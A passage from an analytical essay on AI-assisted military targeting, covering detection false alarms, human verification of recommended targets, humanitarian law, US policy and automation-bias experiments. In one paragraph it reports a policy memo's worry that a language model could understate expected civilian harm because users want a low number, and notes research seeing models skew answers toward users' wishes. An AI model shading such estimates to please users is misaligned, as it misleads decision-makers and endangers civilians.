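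The 2024 American figure of 60 percent is for identifying tanks in several kinds of imagery, while the 2026 Ukrainian figure of 70 percent is for finding many kinds of equipment in drone video, so the two do not show that software improved. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate. Software could detect all of the enemy's equipment and still be useless if it also marked every other object as equipment.

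### Ninety launchers and 198 false alarms

False alarms matter most when the target is rare. For example, a region might contain 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. If the software finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly marks 2 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles as launchers, it produces 90 true detections and 198 false ones.

Careful and hurried analysts both pass 95 percent of the true detections of launchers, but a careful analyst rejects 90 percent of the false detections, while a hurried one rejects only half.

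| Stage | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| The software's detections | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| After a careful check | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |
| After a hurried check | about 86 | 99 | 46% |

This software gives the right answer for 98 percent of all vehicles, yet more than two-thirds of its boxes are wrong. A similar gap could explain why early reports about Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure of about 80 percent accuracy a week into the combat trials, whereas Kraus reports that most detections in the early period were wrong. These can both be true if the 80 percent is the share of objects the software recognised and Kraus is describing the share of boxes that were wrong.

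The share of correct detections falls as targets become rarer. If an air campaign destroys 90 of the 100 launchers and the software stays the same, it will mark nine of the remaining ten and still produce about 198 false detections, so only one box in 23 will be right. An analyst who learned to trust the boxes in the first week of the campaign would have to be far more suspicious of them by the last week.

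The check is worth the time here. Checking 288 boxes takes 9.6 hours at two minutes each and 3.6 hours at 45 seconds each. If the careful analyst works at the slower speed and the hurried one at the faster, the hurried analyst saves six hours but sends 79 more wrong vehicles to the next stage. The software saves a lot of work in either case, since looking at all 10,000 vehicles for 45 seconds each would take 125 hours.

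Kraus quotes one officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be reasonable if the boxes surrounded a column of obvious tanks. But with the launcher software above, a careful analyst would reject about 183 of the 288 boxes, or 64 percent, so somebody who accepted nearly all of them could hardly be checking them.

When officials give assurances that people check the software's recommendations, they rarely say how many those people rejected. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite Schuyler Moore, Central Command's technology chief, who said that people double-checked Maven's recommendations when the US carried out more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Her assurance would be more convincing if it included the number of rejections.

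### Searching where the software marked nothing

In the example, the software does not mark ten of the launchers, so an analyst can check all 288 detections perfectly and still miss all ten. Somebody therefore has to search at least some of the unmarked images too.

People are good at noticing things that a software label doesn't capture. In ArmiyaInform's *50 kilometers under surveillance* (2026), a Ukrainian drone crew describes seeing a vehicle drive into a hangar. The crew found this suspicious and told the duty officer, who sent a small attack drone there. Software might have labelled the vehicle correctly, but it would have had nothing to label once the vehicle was inside. The crew acted on what the vehicle had done and what the hangar might hide.

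Remembering what they saw earlier also helps operators find people on foot. In Gwara Media's *They lie down and don't move when they hear our drone*, a Ukrainian border guard with the callsign Den describes Russian soldiers who sit down in an open field and cover themselves with a special coat when they hear a drone. Den says that experienced operators still find them by their silhouettes and movements. An operator who has just seen a man walking will wonder about a new lump in the grass, but software that judges each frame separately can't use the earlier frames to interpret it. Ukraine's ministry says it is trying to improve how Avengers performs in conditions that include camouflaged targets and dense woods.

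This kind of search is hard to keep up. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline.

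People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In experiments published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers looked for tools in images of packed bags. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but about 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. Trained analysts may do better than volunteers, but the launchers they look for are even rarer. After the software marks 288 vehicles, the other 9,712 include ten launchers, or about one in 971.

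Ukraine's ministry says that Avengers reduces errors caused by fatigue. That is plausible for finding ordinary vehicles, since the five people in Manson's account who watched one drone feed all day also missed a great deal. But the software takes over many of the easy finds that kept analysts alert, leaving them with long stretches in which nothing happens. One Ukrainian Ground Forces advert asks for interpreters who can work at a screen for extended periods "without a change of environment". Mackworth's results suggest that a headquarters would do better to change the task or the person every half hour than to look for people who can endure the monotony.

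If analysts search an image before the software's boxes appear, the boxes can't influence where they look. The Bloomberg figures give a rough idea of the possible gain. If soldiers are right 84 percent of the time, software is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will be right in about 94 percent of cases. The real gain would be smaller, because snow and camouflage cause errors by both, and somebody still has to work out which is right when they disagree. Searching every image without the boxes first would also use up much of the time the software saves, so a headquarters might do it only for the most important areas.

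Searching a random sample of the unmarked vehicles takes less work, but a small sample can mislead. If a reviewer examines 500 of the 9,712 and would recognise any launcher among them, the sample still has a 59 percent chance of containing none of the ten, in which case the reviewer may conclude that the software misses nothing.

Supervisors can learn more by planting images of known launchers among the unmarked images, much as airport security staff test baggage screeners with pictures of weapons. If analysts find only 14 of 20 planted launchers, they probably also miss about 30 percent of the others, provided the others are no better hidden.

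## Validating and approving a recommended target

Once an analyst has confirmed a label, other people must decide whether they may attack the object. This is harder for a building than for a launcher, because a satellite image shows the roof but not what people do under it. In an American artillery headquarters, someone such as the targeting officer makes the last check, according to *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff. That officer works mostly from answers colleagues have already given.

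### Six checks

1. What the target is, and how anybody knows. This is the intelligence analyst's job. Software can collect every image, intercepted message and report linked to the place and suggest a category, such as "militia headquarters". It can't supply an observation that nobody made. The analyst should be able to name one, such as "on 3 May a drone filmed armed men carrying radios inside". If the only answer is that the system lists the place as a headquarters, the check is a formality.

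2. How old each piece of evidence is. The analyst checks this first, and the targeting officer checks again shortly before the strike. Software can sort records by date, but the date is often when somebody last edited the record, not when anybody last saw the place. Suppose 10 percent of a city's buildings change use each year. After seven years only 0.9^7, or 48 percent, of the entries would still be right, even if all of them were right at the start. An officer who looks only at the "last updated" field will miss this.

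3. Whether the sources are independent. The analyst traces each record back to whoever first reported the information. Software can do much of the tracing if the records state their origin, but it can't recover an origin that nobody wrote down. Suppose a building is as likely as not to be military, and reports of this kind are right four times in five. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by four, so three reports make them 64 to 1, or 98 percent. Three copies of one report leave them at 4 to 1. Somebody who just counts the records gets 98 percent in both cases.

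4. Whether the place is on the no-strike list. A targeting officer usually runs this search, and software can do it in a second. But it finds only the protected places that somebody entered, at the coordinates they entered. If the list marks a school by its front gate, 70 metres from the classrooms, a search within 50 metres of the classrooms finds nothing. The usual mistake is to read "no match" as "not protected". Army officers already distrust a similar check. The program that controls their artillery can test a fire mission against map areas where commanders have restricted fire, partly to protect civilians and religious sites. Leaders typically check with airspace managers and colleagues anyway, and Lowrance and colleagues think this is because they doubt that the program has the latest information.

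5. What harm to civilians to expect. A trained estimator works this out with the weapons planners. Software models the blast and multiplies the number of people in the danger area by the share the weapon would probably kill or injure. It can't know who is inside today. The choice of weapon matters a great deal too: a danger radius of 50 metres instead of 30 covers 2.8 times the area. A hurried reviewer only checks that the total is below the permitted limit, without asking how many occupants the software assumed.

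6. Whether the law and the rules of engagement permit the attack. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when it may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. The legal adviser gives an opinion and the commander decides. Software can find the relevant rule or point out a missing signature, but it can't determine how many civilian deaths a radio post is worth. This check has become a formality if the adviser sees a one-line summary and types "no objection".

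### One building, two procedures

An officer can confirm a recommendation by checking that it matches the information the software used. This catches a mistyped coordinate, but it can't catch a mistake in the information itself. To verify the recommendation independently, the officer has to check whether it is correct using evidence it doesn't depend on.

In a hypothetical case, an informant reported seven years ago that a militia ran a radio post in a two-storey building. An analyst entered the report in one database, and two other databases copied it. The software now ranks the building 14th of 60 targets and marks it "high confidence" because the three records agree and yesterday's satellite image shows the building still standing.

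An officer who confirms the recommendation opens the file and finds that the coordinates match the image. The three records agree, the no-strike search finds nothing, and the estimate is two civilian casualties. After three minutes, the officer marks the target as validated. Everything in the file was copied accurately from the databases.

This does damage even if nobody attacks the building, because the databases now contain a fourth record, dated today and marked "validated". An essay from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns about actions based on "recursively validated data", where a system's earlier conclusions are reused to support later ones. The next officer will find more evidence, and more recent evidence, even though nobody has learned anything new about the building.

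A colleague verifying the recommendation first checks the three records and finds that they all come from the informant. If the informant's report had an 80 percent chance of being right, and buildings change use at the rate above, the chance that a radio post is still there is about 38 percent. The colleague then looks through older images, which show that a roof antenna disappeared four years ago and that people have queued outside on weekday mornings for the last three years. A local directory lists a clinic at the address. The no-strike list does include the clinic, but under its old address.

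All this takes 90 minutes. The officer rejects the target, asks the managers of the no-strike list to correct the address, and has all three intelligence records corrected. If only one were corrected, the other two would still agree, and the software might recommend the clinic again next week.

Software could help the second officer at nearly every step, since it can search seven years of images for a missing antenna much faster than a person. Even so, verification takes far more time. Checking 60 targets takes three hours at three minutes each and 90 hours at 90 minutes each. A headquarters that doesn't have time to do this for every target should spend the time it has where a mistake is most likely: on buildings, old records and files based on one source. A rocket launcher that a drone filmed firing two minutes ago needs much less research.

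### Letting the software decide who checks

Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between major powers to produce thousands of targets a day. If an analyst has to recheck every detection, a backlog forms, and targets can flee or open fire before the analyst reaches them. They propose an automatic controller that would decide which steps need a person, based on the software's confidence, the choice of weapon, the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and how much risk the commander accepts. When the commander accepts more risk, a detection with a high confidence score could skip the analyst. A person would always make the final decision to engage.

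The queue is a real problem, and treating every target alike wastes scarce attention. But the proposal relies heavily on the final decision. If 700 of 1,000 detections skip the analyst and 5 percent of those are wrong, 35 mistakes reach the last officer unreviewed. That officer must then also do the analyst's work, probably in less time than the analyst would have had. The paper also treats the software's scores as probabilities, which they often aren't. And a high score for a picture of the clinic would not show how old the record is.

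The controller would also change the commander's job. Before seeing any of the night's targets, the commander would decide how much risk to accept. That decision could matter more than any single approval because it changes how many of the targets an analyst examines.

### When the target arrives ranked and packaged

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imaginary case that shows when the legal adviser becomes involved. The software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already nearby. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates the harm estimate. The commander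 and the legal adviser appear only at this point, to weigh the extra harm against the chance that the target escapes.

That is a proper legal question, and the updated estimate helps them answer it. But a legal adviser who joins while colleagues are still building a file can ask what the place is and who identified it. One who receives a finished file is more likely to face a choice between bomb A and bomb B. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the way a choice is presented affects what people choose. Waiting until the people queuing outside have gone home may be the best option for the clinic's neighbours, but it's easy to overlook if it isn't on the screen.

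The adviser therefore needs to see the inputs to the harm estimate as well as the total, including how many people the software assumed were inside, at what hour, and which weapon it modeled. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that a language model could understate the harm because its users want to hear a low number. Researchers have seen models skew their answers toward what users want to hear in experiments, but the memo gives no example from a real targeting system.

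For the commander, the ranking itself needs explaining. Suppose the software scores targets like this:

score = military value × confidence ÷ minutes needed to strike

A headquarters with a value of 10, a confidence of 50 percent and a strike time of ten minutes scores 0.5. A lorry with a value of 4, a confidence of 95 percent and a strike time of five minutes scores 0.76, so it ranks higher. That may be sensible on a busy night, but a commander who reads the list as an order of importance will misread it. The memo describes a related problem, in which software learns to favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm.

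Commanders also decide how many people share the work. Lowrance and colleagues would let several targeting officers authorise attacks and let a busy cell pass targets to a quieter one. This shortens the queue, but officers in the quieter cell may know nothing about the town and so depend even more on the file.

### What humanitarian law requires

The main treaty text is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts that customary law, which binds all states, contains many of the same duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

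- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive
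- warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances don't permit it
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, where several would give a similar advantage

If it is unclear whether a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house or school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the protocol also requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. The clinic has further protection as a medical facility. Even if fighters used it to attack, the other side would normally have to give a warning and time to comply before the clinic lost that protection.

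"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so software that makes a check easier can also raise the standard officers must meet. An officer in 1990 might have had no way to see seven years of images before a strike. If an officer today can open them with one click, it is much harder to argue that checking them wasn't feasible.

The ICRC accepts that a well-designed system can help commanders use all the information available to them. But it considers that relying on a single output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to verify targets. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge the output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate. It notes that armies already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC can't make law for states, and they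 may dispute how much scrutiny is enough, but its reading of the duty is convincing because an officer who only compares a recommendation with its own source has verified very little.

### American policy in 2026

The best-known American rule is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. INSS reads it more broadly, as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI-based systems in operations. But the directive is about weapons, so it wouldn't cover a program that put a clinic on a target list.

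The law of war still applies to the strike. *DoW Issuances*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists the department's law-of-war programme, dated July 2020, among the directives in force. American commanders therefore have a general duty to follow the law, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't define a proper check of a software recommendation.

That may change, because in June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no updated version appears to be public. The memorandum holds commanders "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but it doesn't mention the validation of targets.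 It also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, though corrective action after an air strike comes too late to change the outcome.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee draft that would extend the directive to software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. The draft leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. A Senate committee's draft, which Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, is more specific. It would require systems to allow human intervention and to record the data and logic behind target selection, and it would have the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses.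 Liang notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include such rules in the defence bill.

Some proposals would treat targeting software as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for counting the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory legal reviews of such software as a "means or method of warfare". A review would require someone to examine the software before its first use. But lawyers are used to reviewing weapons that stay the same for years, and the XVIII Airborne Corps had algorithms retrained overnight. The rule would need to specify which updates require a new review, or the software in use would soon differ from the version that was approved.

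DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard. This is better than asking whether a human is in the loop, since both officers in the clinic example were in the loop. Units still need practical steps for applying the standard, such as tracing each source to its origin. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, has published an article with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine hasn't yet supplied them. In the article's scenario, an officer has only seconds to authorise an attack, too little time for any of the six checks.

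### Responsibility without control

Critics often argue that these systems leave people responsible for decisions they don't control. People normally deserve blame for a decision only if they could have known what they were doing and could have acted differently. An officer who can't see why the software chose a target doesn't meet the first condition, and one who has no time to refuse doesn't meet the second. The officer's approval then mainly protects everyone else from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

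An officer can sometimes validate a target without knowing why the software recommended it. The officer who verified the clinic used images and the directory, and didn't need to know how the software calculated its ranking. Hidden reasons are a much bigger problem when software rates people, as journalists say Lavender does, because the pattern in the data may be the only evidence. An officer who can't see that pattern has nothing to verify and shouldn't approve the target.

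Lack of time is a more serious problem, but its effect depends largely on what happens if the officer does nothing. An officer with four seconds can withhold approval if the attack requires it, but if the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, four seconds may not be enough even to read the label. Even an officer who is allowed to refuse can be under heavy pressure not to. One who refused every recommendation they couldn't check might refuse nearly all of them, and would probably soon lose the job.

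Much of the responsibility therefore lies with others, though the officer keeps some because they can often ask for another source or decline. A commander who demands more approvals an hour than people can properly make is responsible for the weak checks that result. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) adds a group that critics tend to forget, the people who fit the software into an organisation and make sure users understand what it shows. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but its point applies here too. If users had to go through three menus to find a record's age, the integrators who accepted that screen share the blame for a resulting failure, even though people tend to attribute such failures to a design fault or a user's error.

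Courts may find it hard to convict anyone for a mistaken strike. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and an officer who approved a target because he honestly believed an old record may have had neither. A superior's criminal liability for subordinates usually depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, so the officer's honest mistake can protect the commander as well. The ICRC concedes that these systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. The state can still owe compensation for an unlawful strike.

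Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would at least stop people from shifting the blame to one another. But if the named person can't delay the strike or order another check, they become the "crumple zone" that critics fear, someone who takes the blame for a decision they had little control over.

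### Commanders have always relied on staff work

No commander has ever checked everything. A general in 2003 with 2,000 people working on targets couldn't reopen their files or know how each of them had reasoned. The law doesn't expect this, and it lets commanders rely on subordinates when that is reasonable. Relying on work they can't personally repeat therefore can't by itself excuse commanders from responsibility or make an attack unlawful.

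Staff work has also failed in the same way as the three-minute check. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said its staff had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency and had worked out the wrong location from a street address. The embassy had moved to the site three years earlier, but the databases of places to avoid still had its old address. Reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that contained the same mistake. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who presented this account in Beijing, called the process circular. China rejected the explanation. If it is accurate, several layers of human staff confirmed the target without verifying it.

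A commander can ask an analyst "How do you know?" and follow up when the answer is vague, and the analyst may volunteer that the evidence seems thin. A language model will also answer, but its answer may be a plausible explanation written afterwards rather than an account of how the software reached its recommendation. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision.

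Clark's description fits some tools better than others, since anyone can recheck a list that ranks aircraft by distance and fuel. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. But Clark is right about the value of different people. A careless analyst affects only the files they handle, while a fault in shared software can affect every file in the headquarters, and reviewers using the same display may all miss it.

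The comparison holds best when a commander has the same grounds for trusting the software as for trusting a good staff. Commanders learn over months which officers are reliable. They could learn how reliable a targeting process is by having a separate team verify a random sample of validated files from scratch. If the team checks 60 files and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. At the average rate of the first weeks of the war with Iran, about 340 strikes a day, that would mean up to 17 wrong targets daily. Checking 300 files without finding a mistake would lower the upper limit to 1 percent. At 90 minutes per file, this would take 450 hours, or a little over one 40-hour week for a team of 11.

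## Experiments on how well people judge machine advice

Spot checks show how often a targeting process goes wrong overall, but during a shift the headquarters still depends on an officer to notice when a particular recommendation is wrong, and to accept a correct one even when it is unwelcome. Two American accidents are the usual examples of people failing to do this. In 2003, missile crews trusted a machine that was wrong, and in 1988 a warship's crew disregarded accurate data.

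### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The crews were watching for Iraqi missiles among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would still have raised about four false alarms.

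The Army Research Laboratory reviewed the shootdowns for General Michael Vane, who complained of the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, described a complex mix of human and machine failures in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017). He argued that a poorly trained crew turns such a weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense adds that the F-18 shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. Trust was only part of the problem. Brookings judges that fast automated action alone was probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado.

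In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending one with a military code. The display didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing, so they had to compare successive altitude readings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. That account slightly oversimplifies what happened, because the crew may have misread the display without deciding to distrust it.

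In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) attribute part of the contrast to the services' training and procedures, which they say favoured the system's judgement in the Army's use of Patriot and the human's in the Navy's use of Aegis. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on software developers who knew too little about how crews would use their product. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran, a fault that a more sceptical crew couldn't have repaired. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the machine.

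Accident reports cover only the cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often crews were right to follow Patriot or to overrule Aegis. Experiments can measure how often people are right to follow or overrule a machine's advice, provided the researcher knows the right answer in every trial.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The most direct experiment on future officers is the one by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. After five practice rounds, each person did ten trials, most of which went like this:

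1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.
2. An adviser gave an answer. The screen described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right.
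3. The participant saw their first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

In the five harder trials, the picture sometimes hid one of the features completely, so nobody could check the advice. The researchers therefore measured automation bias only in the five easier trials.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
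| The same error as a share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two pairs of percentages for following wrong advice have different denominators. The lower pair divides the errors by all the trials, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. About half the advice was wrong, so the 20 cadet errors came from roughly 258 opportunities, or 7.8 percent, and the 143 civilian errors from roughly 796, or 18 percent. The researchers' adjusted estimates, which also allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, are close to these figures. The higher pair is the better measure of how often people follow the machine when it is wrong, which was about one time in 12 for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians.

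Cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to accept help. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

### Did people really reject correct advice?

The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent almost certainly include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so they are not good evidence that both groups often refused good advice. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The cadets did 1,180 easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice. The published total is 516,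 which is so close to 524 that the researchers can't have removed the trials in which adviser and cadet agreed.

A rough correction gives different rejection rates for cadets and civilians. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 trials. They changed their answer in 29 of these, so they rejected the advice about half the time. The same calculation for civilians gives about 382 contradictions and 78 changes, a rejection rate of 80 percent. These estimates are uncertain because the real trials had a time limit and were harder than practice. But the groups may have differed greatly even though the published figures are nearly equal, and those figures don't establish that the cadets' resistance to wrong advice made them just as resistant to correct advice.

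A more basic problem is that the adviser was right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Participants didn't know this, but anyone who ignored the adviser in every trial would have lost nothing on average. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in their own judgement.

### The adviser's credentials

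The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 and 6.1 percent). The civilians in this comparison hardly reacted to either description. The paper's summary tables give overall rates of changed answers about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio between the cadets' rates in the two testing conditions is safer to use than the rates themselves.

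Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be a sensible habit in a real headquarters, as long as the testing was honest and relevant. But in the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had only a one-sentence description to judge by. A supplier's unsupported assurance might have influenced them just as much.

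The cadets' opinions about AI were mixed, which fits their behaviour. They were more likely than the civilians both to find it exciting and to worry that it was dangerous. Civilians who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

The experiment didn't test whether West Point's teaching, which includes AI and decision-making, explains the difference between cadets and civilians. The academy may attract people who are already hard to sway. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after two and a half years of public experience with ChatGPT. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft hasn't changed in that time, which is true, but people's expectations of a machine adviser may have. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part,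 and those who did were students taking a 12-minute survey, not operators at the end of a night shift. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

In a 1999 experiment on errors of omission, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of the important events. Those with an aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, although the gauges showed them plainly.

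### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

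If the curve holds for soldiers, a one-hour briefing on a new system could do harm by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. The evidence is weaker for people who know the most about AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. In the West Point study, background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for the other factors. The curve could still be right, because the researchers tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a rise followed by a levelling off.

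Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could fairly stand in for the military because there was no reason to expect the two to differ on this task. The cadets' practice scores and resistance to wrong advice count against that assumption. The survey is still useful for comparing people with different backgrounds, but its error rates shouldn't be applied to trained staff.

### Strike decisions by military personnel

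In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it closed when participants were given more detailed information.

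The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky uses this to criticise legal scholars who assume that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. The criticism is fair, since many of these scholars cite no experiments. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, goes further and describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

Both conclusions depend on how accurate the recommendations were supposed to be. Suppose human officers and software are each right about 70 targets in 100, and participants approve 90 of the humans' targets and 80 of the software's. Participants trust the software less, which looks like aversion, but they still approve at least ten of its wrong targets. Approval rates show which source people prefer. Researchers also need to know which recommendations were right to judge whether people rely on the software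 too much.

Participants in an experiment also have no backlog of targets and no superior asking why a strike is late. They know that researchers are watching, and may look harder than they would on an ordinary shift. The study is good evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to software when they have time to think about a serious decision, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat its advice by their 80th decision in an hour.

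For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. They read nine descriptions of AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated their trust in each. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilians it killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The highest level of civilian deaths had the biggest effect, lowering average trust to 0.47.

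These officers had reservations about AI, but their ratings measure stated trust and can't show whether they would catch a mistake. Some of the ratings may not be about AI, since an officer who marks down a technology for killing a very large number of civilians would presumably mark down a howitzer for the same reason. One respondent wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The launcher-detection software in the earlier example would have met that standard, although most of its detections were wrong.

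### When the machine is nearly always right

People are worse at catching errors when they have stopped expecting them. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was consistently high than with one whose accuracy varied.

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues showed this in 1993 with volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 82 percent of the computer's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when it stayed constant. Those whose computer was constantly mediocre did no better than those whose computer was constantly good, so steadiness seems to have mattered more than accuracy here. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught most failures whether or not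 the computer's reliability varied. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that greater accuracy increases automation bias therefore goes a little further than this comparison supports.

Checking less can be reasonable when errors are rare. An officer who checks carefully finds several mistakes a shift if one recommendation in ten is wrong, but may find none in a week if one in 500 is wrong, while other work piles up. Rare errors are also harder to see, as with the tools in the baggage images.

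Better software can therefore let more errors through, although it doesn't have to:

errors that get through = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people miss

The next table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, with invented figures for how much people miss.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations | Share that people miss | Errors that get through |
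|---|---|---|---|
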